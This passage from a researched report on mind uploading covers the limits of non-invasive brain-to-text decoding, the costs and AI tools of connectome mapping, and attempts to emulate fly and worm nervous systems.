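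Noise controls have since undermined some results from MEG as well. Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues introduced an influential method in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025). For each word a person hears, the software extracts three seconds of signal, starting when the word begins. A network then processes all the segments from a sentence together. Because the segments overlap, the network can infer how long each word lasted and predict, for instance, that a very short one is "the".

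Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, replaced the MEG with a synthetic signal unrelated to any brain. The method still identified 22.0 per cent of words from a list of 50, compared with 22.3 per cent on real recordings. When they made the network decode each word separately, so that it couldn't use the overlap, it identified 9.5 per cent on real MEG and 5.8 per cent on the synthetic signal.

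They then built a decoder without the shortcut and tested it on short sentences a patient might need, made from a 92-word vocabulary. The recordings came from one person listening to speech. For each word, the decoder averaged its predictions from five separate times the person had heard it. A language model then helped choose the most plausible sentence.

| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
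| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |
| Brain predictions assigned to the wrong words, and language model | 88.3% |
| Brain recordings and language model | 36.6% |

The recordings clearly matter here, because the language model alone makes twice as many errors. With only one recording of each word, the error rate rises to 65.6 per cent. The conditions were also easier than real use, because the decoder knew when each word began and how many words the sentence had. According to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), the best earlier error rate for whole sentences of heard speech was 88 per cent.

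### Typing, listening and silent thought

The best-known results come from Meta's Brain2Qwerty, which decodes sentences while people type them. The first version used recordings from 35 people. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that it got 29 per cent of characters wrong with MEG and 65 per cent with EEG. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), an earlier account of the same work, gives 32 and 67 per cent. EEG's higher error rate is a problem for the upload plan, because EEG caps are portable, while most MEG machines need a magnetically shielded room and can't be worn in daily life. Portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature may eventually change this.

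For the second version, described in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The word error rate averaged 39 per cent, and was 22 per cent for the best participant. Without a language model it averaged 55 per cent, so much of the accuracy came from the brain signal. Jayalath and Parker Jones ran their synthetic control on the first version and found that timing explained little of its performance. The second version doesn't use keystroke timing. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports word accuracy of 8 per cent for other non-invasive methods and 61 per cent for Meta's own, though those methods attempted different tasks.

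The language model improved word accuracy but raised the character error rate from 28 to 31 per cent. When the signal was unclear, it still wrote a fluent sentence, so a person reading the output could not tell when it was wrong. For example, when one participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

Typing is also an unusually favourable case. The signal comes mainly from the motor cortex as it moves the fingers, so the system decodes a movement more than a thought. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which introduces a contest in decoding heard words, notes that there is no clear way for people who can't move their fingers to use such a system. Surgical implants are also still much more accurate, getting under 2 per cent of typed words wrong.

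*LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest dataset for heard speech. One person listened to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and test sentences in an MEG machine, and 32 others listened for about 40 minutes each. The 80 hours are eight times as much as any earlier dataset outside the same project has from one person. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) describes a system, built using these recordings, that ranks 50 candidate words for each word heard. The right word was in the top ten 64 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance and 47 per cent for the previous system. It came first about 12 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent by chance. The network processes up to 50 overlapping stretches of signal together, so word durations may account for some of its score. Yang and Duan, who also worked on the original noise control, are at a company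 called Uploading Inc.

Word decoding keeps improving with more data. Meta found that accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the quantity of recordings doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Sato and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern in 175 hours of EEG from one person reading aloud. Their model picked the right segment of speech out of 512 in 48.5 per cent of cases, but did far worse when they cut the data to about three hours, a typical amount at the time. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) used 49 hours of recordings from one person silently reading about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes, shown one at a time in randomly changing fonts and colours. Decoding was reliably better than chance and was still improving at the end.

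Decoders benefit most from more recording of the same person. Mantegna and colleagues note that they do better on datasets with many hours from one individual than on datasets with more total hours spread over many people. Training on one heavily recorded person and then fine-tuning on 40 minutes from somebody else makes up for part of the difference. Recordings from ten thousand strangers might therefore give an upload a useful start, but much of the data would have to come from the person being reproduced.

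All of these systems learned from cases where researchers knew what the person was hearing, reading or typing. An upload would have to express thoughts that nobody had dictated, and the evidence that EEG can decode such thoughts is much weaker. Marquardt and colleagues describe an experiment by Csaky and colleagues with a vocabulary of five words. Silent reading could be decoded with 30 to 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent by chance. When participants said the words to themselves, accuracy fell to about chance across a wide range of methods.

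Marquardt and colleagues think the obstacle is the training data. To learn to read an inner monologue, a network needs recordings labelled with what the person was thinking at each moment, and the only way to get those labels would be a device that already reads thoughts. People can report a thought afterwards, but they can't date it to within a few hundredths of a second, which is about how long useful features of the signal last. Researchers can tell people what to think and when, but the recording then includes the brain's response to the instruction. Thinking on cue is also tedious, and nobody can tell if participants stop doing it. A decoder trained on reading or listening might transfer to silent thought. Surgical implants can pick up inner speech from the motor cortex, so the information exists in the brain, but nobody has shown that enough of it reaches the scalp.

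### What plausible EEG would prove

If a network trained on EEG generated recordings that neurologists couldn't tell from real ones, this would show that it had learned the statistics of the signal. Training would reward it for predicting what makes up most of the signal, which is rhythms, blinks and muscle activity, and it could do that very well without containing any beliefs or memories. It wouldn't even be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because its output would resemble a person's EEG without matching it.

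A better test would be whether the network can predict how one person's brain responds to sentences they have never heard, more accurately than a model of the average person can. Success would mean that the network had learned something specific to that person, but possibly nothing about their mind, because EEGs also vary with head shape, skull thickness and cap position.

Conversation would be more persuasive but easier to misread. If the software that turns the EEG into text contained a language model, it could produce fluent and even characteristic replies when the EEG meant nothing, as Brain2Qwerty did with the stairs. Testers could therefore run the noise control on the upload, replacing the generated EEG with noise or with EEG generated for somebody else, and see whether the person's friends noticed. They would also need to compare the upload with a language model trained on the person's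 letters and messages, without any EEG. If the friends couldn't tell the two apart, the recordings would have added nothing the friends could detect.

An upload that passed these tests would be a good imitation, which might be enough for some purposes. To be a copy, it would also have to know things that the person knew but never thought of while wearing the EEG cap. Giving the name of the person's childhood teacher, if the name was never mentioned in the training data, would be strong evidence of a copy, but the proposal doesn't explain how an upload could do this.

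## How far has connectome mapping come, and how much of it is done by AI?

A scan of the synapses could pick up memories that an EEG recording misses. Researchers in connectomics, the field that maps synapses, have so far completed maps of only very small nervous systems. In mice and humans, they have mapped samples of about a cubic millimetre.

### Preparing and imaging the tissue

Chemical fixatives lock a brain's proteins and membranes in place before the tissue can break down. For electron microscopy, technicians then stain the tissue with heavy metals, which make the membranes visible, and set it in resin. A diamond knife cuts the resin into slices about 30 nanometres thick, so one millimetre of brain yields about 33,000 slices.

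The team behind the newest fly map instead used an ion beam to shave a few nanometres at a time off the tissue, photographing each newly exposed surface. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, producing 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side. At that rate, one microscope would need about 46,000 years to image a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres, though machines that scan with many electron beams at once are several hundred times faster.

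Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that neurons can be traced with an ordinary light microscope. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. When they add water, the gel swells and pulls the molecules apart evenly. A light microscope normally can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, which is much too coarse for tracing neurons. LICONN, a method that expands tissue about 16 times, resolves details of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth, which is enough to trace all the neurons in a small piece of mouse cortex.

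An electron micrograph shows a synapse's size and the packets of neurotransmitter ready for release, but different receptor proteins look alike in it. Antibodies can label the receptors, though only one or two kinds per section. For the male fly map, a neural network predicted each neuron's transmitter from the images. But a transmitter's effect depends on the receptor. Glutamate usually excites neurons in mammals, whereas Berg and colleagues describe a fly neuron that uses it to inhibit others.

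In expanded tissue, researchers can label four to six proteins at a time with fluorescent antibodies, and about 20 by washing and restaining the sample. This lets them see which receptors a synapse has, but they must image the whole sample again after each extra round of staining.

Fluorescent labels can also help with tracing. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes neurons produce different combinations of marker proteins, giving each cell its own "barcode". Twenty such proteins, each either present or absent, would give about a million combinations. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if the stretch between them is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept.

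### From the worm to a cubic millimetre of cortex

The first attempt to have a computer trace neurons failed. When the biologist Gerry Rubin joined the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Britain in 1971, it had already bought a large computer to map the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, he recalls that the team took about two years to realise that computers were nowhere near powerful enough. The team instead traced the neurons by hand, using coloured markers on photographic prints.

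| Tissue | Published | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | Complete; about ten more since |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | About 166,700 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | In progress | About 100,000 | Several brains imaged; proofreading under way |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | Traced by software; a small fraction proofread |
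| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | Traced by software; 104 neurons fully proofread |

The mouse sample is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain and comes from MICrONS, an American government project that also recorded neural activity in the same tissue. The human sample is roughly a millionth of a human brain.

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male fly map, published on 3 September 2026, the largest brain map to date. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it is the first to include a fly's brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

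"Complete" means the map includes essentially every neuron, but not every connection. The software found 312 million sites where a neuron receives input. Berg and colleagues estimate that about 82 per cent of its detections were real and that it found 81 per cent of the real sites. Only 40.1 per cent of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the others end on small fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. The missing connections matter less for a generic model, because strongly connected neurons usually share many synapses and some of them will be on the map, but someone trying to copy an individual fly would have to find the rest.

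To compare animals, researchers also have to sort the neurons into types. Berg and colleagues compared the cells' shapes and their connections. For each neuron they listed how many synapses it shared with every known cell type, then measured how similar two such lists, $a$ and $b$, were:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The formula compares the proportions of synapses rather than their total number, so two neurons can match even if the software found twice as many synapses in one animal as in the other. People then checked the groupings. Of the male's neurons, 97.5 per cent matched a type in an earlier map, and the team had to revise only about 4 per cent of the labels in the female brain. An earlier comparison between two fly maps had required revising more than 44 per cent. This agreement suggests that a fly's cell types are real and stable,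 which helps researchers pool data from several animals.

### How software traces a neuron

A 2018 review, *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity*, describes the usual procedure. People colour in the neurons in a small sample by hand. A neural network learns from these examples to predict whether each voxel lies on a boundary between cells. Software then fills in the regions enclosed by the boundaries and joins the resulting pieces into whole neurons.

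The male fly team used a different design, the flood-filling network. It starts from one point inside a cell and examines a small cube of the image together with its current estimate of the cell's extent. It estimates which other voxels in the cube belong to the same cell, moves to where the cell leaves the cube, and repeats these steps until there are no positions left to move to.

Before tracing begins, other software has to align the images. Michał Januszewski of Google Research told Ars Technica, as quoted by International Business Times Australia, that the separately imaged blocks of fly tissue don't quite meet. His team used a generative model to make the tissue look seamless. This simplifies the later steps, but the model fills the gaps with a guess at what the tissue looked like.

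*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* defines two kinds of tracing error. In a false split, the software leaves out part of a neuron, so the synapses on that part are missing from the cell's list of connections. In a false merge, it attaches a piece of another neuron, giving the cell connections it never had. Errors are especially common in thin axons. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* reports that missing or shifted sections caused many of the errors in the female fly, and that the software also traced unusually dark cells poorly, perhaps because dissection had damaged them.

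A low error rate isn't enough for long axons. Suppose that errors occur at random, on average once every $d$ millimetres. The chance of tracing an axon of length $L$ without a mistake is then

$$P = e^{-L/d}$$

Software that looks excellent on a small image can still leave people with a lot of work, because errors accumulate along an axon. As an illustration, software that makes one error per millimetre will make about 40 errors on an axon 40 millimetres long. If it becomes ten times as accurate, it will still make about four, and only 2 per cent of such axons will be free of errors.

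### Proofreading and PATHFINDER

Proofreaders inspect the traced neurons on a screen, cut off pieces that don't belong and attach missing ones. Proofreading the male fly connectome took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron. Schons writes in his essay for Asimov Press that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders and their software had made 1,046,656 corrections to the MICrONS sample by September 2024. The proofreaders concentrated on the neurons that particular studies needed, so some neurons are traced much more completely than others.

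Proofreading is now the largest cost in mapping, according to Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*. Checking every traced object in a large sample is not feasible, so teams aim for a chosen level of completeness, according to *Autoproof* (2025). Martinez and colleagues found that simple measures of the whole network stabilize as corrections accumulate, which could tell a team when to stop. Stopping at that point would suit a generic brain model, but many individual connections can still be wrong, and a copy of a person may depend on those.

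Software has begun to take over some of the correcting. NEURD, one such program, removes wrongly attached pieces. PATHFINDER, which Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, in *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, introduced in May 2025, goes further and assembles whole neurons in three steps:

1. It traces the images into fragments.
2. It finds possible ways of joining the fragments.
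3. A neural network scores whether the resulting shape is plausible for a neuron, and the system rejects joins that score badly.

The scoring network learned what neurons look like from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. In a test on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. Its developers calculate that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates.

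The third step relies on a prior, an assumption about what neurons usually look like. If a neuron has an unusual shape, the system could reject a correct join or prefer a wrong one that looks more ordinary. Proofreaders might overlook these mistakes because the result looks like a normal neuron. However, the fragments are at least real tissue, and a proofreader who doubts a join can check the image.

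### What would a whole mouse brain cost?

Schons summarises a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping all 70 million or so neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. The proofreading estimate may have been optimistic, since Schons puts the current cost at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain. However, many of a mouse's neurons are smaller than the cortical ones people usually proofread.

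Schons now sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. PATHFINDER alone would not reduce the cost that far. Dividing the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million, and adding its imaging estimate brings the total to between $280 million and $550 million. He puts PATHFINDER's pace at about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If these are hours of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would still take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 people working for a year.

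The claim therefore also relies on expansion microscopy to make imaging cheaper and on barcodes to make tracing easier. Each is promising, but nobody has shown that they work together on a whole brain. PATHFINDER's results come from electron microscope images, and expansion microscopy saves money by avoiding electron microscopes, so the network would have to be retrained on a different kind of image. The barcodes would also have to reach neurons throughout the brain, including those with the thinnest axons.

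Later in the same essay, Schons estimates more cautiously that if proofreading becomes almost entirely automatic, the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and later ones tens of millions because the microscopes would already be paid for. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the survey he led, lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing "$100M+". The low hundreds of millions is the more believable estimate because it roughly agrees with the calculation above and doesn't depend on every new method succeeding at once.

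As of late 2026, researchers are mapping parts of the mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Zanichelli and colleagues describe current efforts to map samples of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. Google Research said in September 2026 that its work on mice was continuing. McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* cites researchers' estimates that a mouse connectome will take another 10 to 15 years, two to three times as long as Schons's path. The fly teams next plan to map larval zebrafish and adult *Danionella*, a tiny relative, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

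### Scaling to a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, some 2,400 times that of a mouse. The LICONN team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. A microscope running without a break for a year, or 8,760 hours, would therefore cover

$$0.001\ \text{mm}^3 \times \frac{8760}{6.5} \approx 1.3\ \text{mm}^3$$

and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Engineers have built light microscopes that collect voxels 56 times as fast, which would reduce this to about 16,000. The table compares these figures with a fast electron microscope, assuming that it images 200 million voxels a second, each 10 nanometres on a side.

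| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope-year | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast electron microscopy | 6.3 | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN at its published speed | 1.3 | 370 | 900,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | 75 | 7 | 16,000 |

All the figures for whole brains are estimates, because nobody has scanned even a mouse brain in this detail. The estimate of 80 microscope-years for a mouse is close to the Wellcome Trust's figure of 100 (20 microscopes running for five years).

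The lowest estimate for imaging a human brain assumes an untested combination of speed and resolution, because the faster microscopes don't yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron. If they did, 16,000 of them could image a human brain in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, before staff, chemicals, buildings and data storage. Using three rounds of staining instead of one would triple either the imaging time or the number of microscopes needed.

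Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best AI-based compression reduces images by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave 16 to 22 million terabytes. At PATHFINDER's pace, proofreading would take about 18 billion hours, a year's work for nine million people. A human connectome is therefore feasible only if software removes nearly all of the manual checking. Assuming it does, Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that.

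### What AI does and what it cannot speed up

Connectomics at this scale would be impossible without deep learning. Neural networks smooth the seams between blocks, trace cells, find synapses, predict neurotransmitters and increasingly correct tracing errors. They have also begun to trace neurons in expanded tissue. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a review from July 2026, describes AI as essential to the field.

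These are specialised image models that have little in common with a general-purpose AI system. *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers* (Troidl, Knittel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best tracing methods rely on convolutional networks, which look for patterns in small patches of an image and ignore a neuron's overall shape. The paper's alternative uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to decide which points on the surfaces of neurons belong to the same cell. The model has no use outside that task. More general AI may still help to run the work. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, builds AI agents to help construct a wiring diagram of the brain, according to the McGovern Institute. But PATHFINDER and the advances that made the fly maps possible came from better image analysis.

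Software doesn't make the chemistry faster, because fixatives and antibodies have to diffuse through the tissue and gels need hours to set and swell. Preparing one block for expansion microscopy takes roughly four to five days, most of it waiting. Laboratories can process many blocks at once, but that requires more equipment, space and staff. A human brain expanded 16 times in each direction would fill about five cubic metres, and someone would have to cut, stain and mount it in over a million pieces. Imaging speed is also limited, because a microscope has to collect enough electrons or light from every voxel. AI could design better microscopes and run robots that handle the tissue, but people would still have to build the machines and wait for the scans.

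Mistakes in this physical work can be permanent. If the fixative fails to reach part of the brain, or several consecutive sections tear, software can estimate what was there but can't recover it. Researchers mapping mouse brains can start again with another animal, but that isn't possible when the aim is to copy one person.

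## Can wiring diagrams and cell recordings be turned into a working brain model?

A finished connectome lists cells and their contacts, but it doesn't show what they do. To run it as a simulation, modellers must add rules for how each neuron turns input into spikes and how strongly each synapse affects the next cell, a step called functionalization. They have got furthest with the fruit fly, because its map is complete and experimenters can switch chosen cell types on or off in a living fly to check a model's predictions.

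### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of a female fly's brain into a running model of 127,400 neurons. All of them are "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, among the simplest models of a spiking cell. Input pushes the cell's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back toward its resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the cell fires and resets. For neuron $i$:

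$$T\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage and $g_i$ is the recent input, which fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ changes by

$$w_{ji} = s_j\, n_{ji}\, W$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites others and $-1$ if it inhibits them. $W$, the weight of a single synapse, is 0.275 millivolts.

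The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45, so a silent neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire. Solving the equations shows that one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond. So the neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or through fewer synapses several times in quick succession.

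| Ingredient of the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Measured in images of one fly |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Predicted by software that guesses each synapse's transmitter from the images |
| Threshold, leak and delays | Taken from earlier fly experiments and models, with the same values for every neuron |
| Weight of one synapse, $W$ | Chosen so that strong sugar input drives a feeding neuron at about 80 per cent of its maximum |
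| Activity at rest | Assumed to be zero |
| Cell shape, direct electrical contacts, neuropeptides, hunger, learning | Left out |

The team tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When the team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

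They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate one cell type at a time. The model predicted that 11 of the 106 cell types would make MN9 fire, and activating 10 of those did make flies lift the proboscis. Activating 4 of the other 95 did too. The model was therefore right about 101 cell types, but predicting no effect for every type would have been right about 92, because only 14 made flies lift the proboscis.

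Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent without this screen. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives the accuracy as 95 per cent. The original paper doesn't contain that figure, as *Муха на экране* in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант points out. The figure matches the score in the screen, which may be where it came from.

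One prediction contradicted researchers' earlier suggestion that taste neurons known as Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though they couldn't silence it when the sugar signal was strong. Activating them in living flies likewise made the flies less likely to reach for a weak sugar solution but didn't stop them from taking a strong one.

The model's mistakes mostly have identifiable causes. A cell type called Phantom makes live flies extend the proboscis, probably by silencing another inhibitory cell. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Usnea, another cell type the model mispredicted, seems to signal with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The results also depend on the team's assumption that glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, inhibits them. When the team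 assumed that it excites them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false positive rate rose from 1 to 16 per cent. By contrast, changing $W$ by 30 per cent in either direction reduced overall accuracy only to between 85 and 88 per cent.

Shiu and colleagues expect the model to get the direction of changes in firing rates right, but not the rates themselves. Each run lasts one second, and the circuits are reflexes in which a signal crosses a few synapses between a sense organ and a muscle. The wiring and guesses about which transmitters the neurons use are surprisingly informative about such reflexes. The tests don't show whether the same simplifications would work for courtship or navigation, where hunger, arousal and memory change the response to the same stimulus.

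### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a real uploaded animal". The company's technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. It describes a combination of published parts: the 2024 brain model, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan. They run in a loop:

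1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates chosen sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and converts it into instructions such as walk, turn, groom or feed.
4. Controllers in the virtual body carry out the instructions. The body moves, which changes what it senses, and the loop repeats.

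The connectome determines only how activity spreads from the sensory neurons to the output neurons. Engineers decided by hand how strongly each event should excite the sensory neurons and how sharply a given firing rate should make the fly turn. The walking came from controllers already trained to imitate real flies. Eon used only a handful of the over 1,000 neurons that descend from a fly's brain. The company also concedes that the visual activity in the video is "decorative", because it hardly influences what the fly does.

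Critics focused on this division of labour. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that in a real fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated leg movements, and that the model contains none of them. A short script that made the simulated fly groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees. The critique responds that, by that standard, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

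People who want emulation to succeed also objected. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns against "science by press release" and calls for agreed criteria for success. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had released the code for the existing brain model but not for the new link between brain and body. According to Троицкий вариант, Eon had still not published a peer-reviewed paper on the link by October 2026.

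Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team responded with a deliberately absurd model, described in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body. They kept the worm network fixed and trained a second network, between it and the fly's legs, to reproduce a real fly's steps by trial and error. The combined model walked, which shows that a trained link can produce realistic behaviour even when the brain belongs to another animal.

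The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used similar training to join its parts, but Eon's post says the links were set by hand and the controllers were trained by imitation. The objection applies in either case, because the controllers could walk before anyone attached a brain to them. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result wasn't a full copy of a fly and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

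The sphinx's public reviewers point out that it also has weaknesses. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but they hadn't tried one. Worms and flies both use rhythmic circuits to move, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. One reviewer also asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly, and nobody working on embodied models has a settled answer.

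In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller with the exact structure of the fly connectome and trained it to move a virtual fly. It did better than controllers built on rewired or random networks. This suggests that the fly's wiring is well suited to moving a fly, but the trained controller could still use that wiring in a way that no real fly does.

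Two connectomes published in 2026 include the nerve cord, so modellers can now replace some of what Eon had to invent with mapped wiring. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, which covers one of them, describes a nervous system made up of local circuits distributed through the body, rather than a brain that simply issues commands to it. A model of the brain alone would miss those circuits.

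The release of the male fly connectome prompted many amateur demonstrations in which "fly brains" played video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single track and couldn't play others. Several demonstrations relied on a flexible trained network attached to the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself during training. He concludes that running an intact connectome all the way from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

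### Why the worm still resists

One reviewer of the sphinx paper calls the modelling of worm behaviour "largely unsatisfying", even though the worm should be the easiest animal to emulate, with only 302 neurons and a wiring map dating from 1986.

One reason is that the worm's map doesn't show which connections excite and which inhibit. Most worm neurons also don't fire spikes. Their voltage varies smoothly, and the response differs from cell to cell, so the fly model's single threshold for every neuron would make little sense.

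Much of the worm's signalling also happens outside the wiring. Neurons release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers activated worm neurons and found that the connectome alone poorly predicted how the activity spread.

Having few neurons may make a nervous system harder to model. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that when there are only a few hundred cells, each has its own function, so one badly modelled neuron can ruin a behaviour. In a brain of 100,000 neurons, the commenter says, many cells have similar functions and errors should partly cancel out. Artificial networks partly support this, since they tolerate a lot of damage and rounding. Another commenter replies that errors cancel only if they are independent. This commenter notes that a tiny dose of LSD alters the whole brain because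 it acts on the same kind of receptor everywhere, and that a model missing a signalling pathway would have the same error in every cell that uses it. The fly model's failures fit the second argument, since they occurred among inhibitory cells and cells that use neuropeptides.

BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, is the most complete attempt to model a worm so far. It simulates 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, in a soft virtual body that swims toward food. Each neuron has several compartments so that signals can vary along the cell. The team adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of model neurons rose and fell together as it does in recordings from live worms. This makes the model more realistic than one based on wiring alone, but because the team fitted it to those recordings, its agreement with them can't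 also be used to test it.

A large group of neuroscientists led by Gal Haspel has proposed collecting the missing data directly. Researchers would record as many of a worm's neurons as possible while using light to switch individual ones on and off, then repeat this in many animals. The worm suits this approach because it is transparent and each of its neurons can be identified in every worm, so researchers can combine data from thousands of them.

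In such a project, stimulating each of 302 neurons ten times, at one stimulation a minute, would take about 50 hours. Testing every pair the same way, to learn how their effects combine, would take about 7,600 hours, or 10 months of uninterrupted experiments, though many microscopes could share the work. Testing every combination of three would take about 87 years, so a model would have to predict most combinations from the simpler cases. If a model couldn't do that for 302 neurons, with nearly every cell accessible, there would be little reason to expect the approach to work for a mouse.

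### How far does wiring determine activity?

The same wiring can support different activity. Троицкий вариант mentions neuroscientist Eve Marder's classic work on a small group of lobster nerve cells, in which neuromodulators make one network produce quite different behaviour. A connectome narrows down what a circuit might do, but modellers need other information to choose among the remaining possibilities.

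For the fly's visual system, Lappalainen and colleagues inferred that information from the task the circuit performs. In 2024 they built a network of tens of thousands of neurons of 64 types, connected according to the connectome. They left unknown properties, such as the cells' response speeds, adjustable and trained the network to detect motion in videos. According to Троицкий вариант, the trained model predicted neural activity it hadn't been trained on and agreed with data from about two dozen independent studies.

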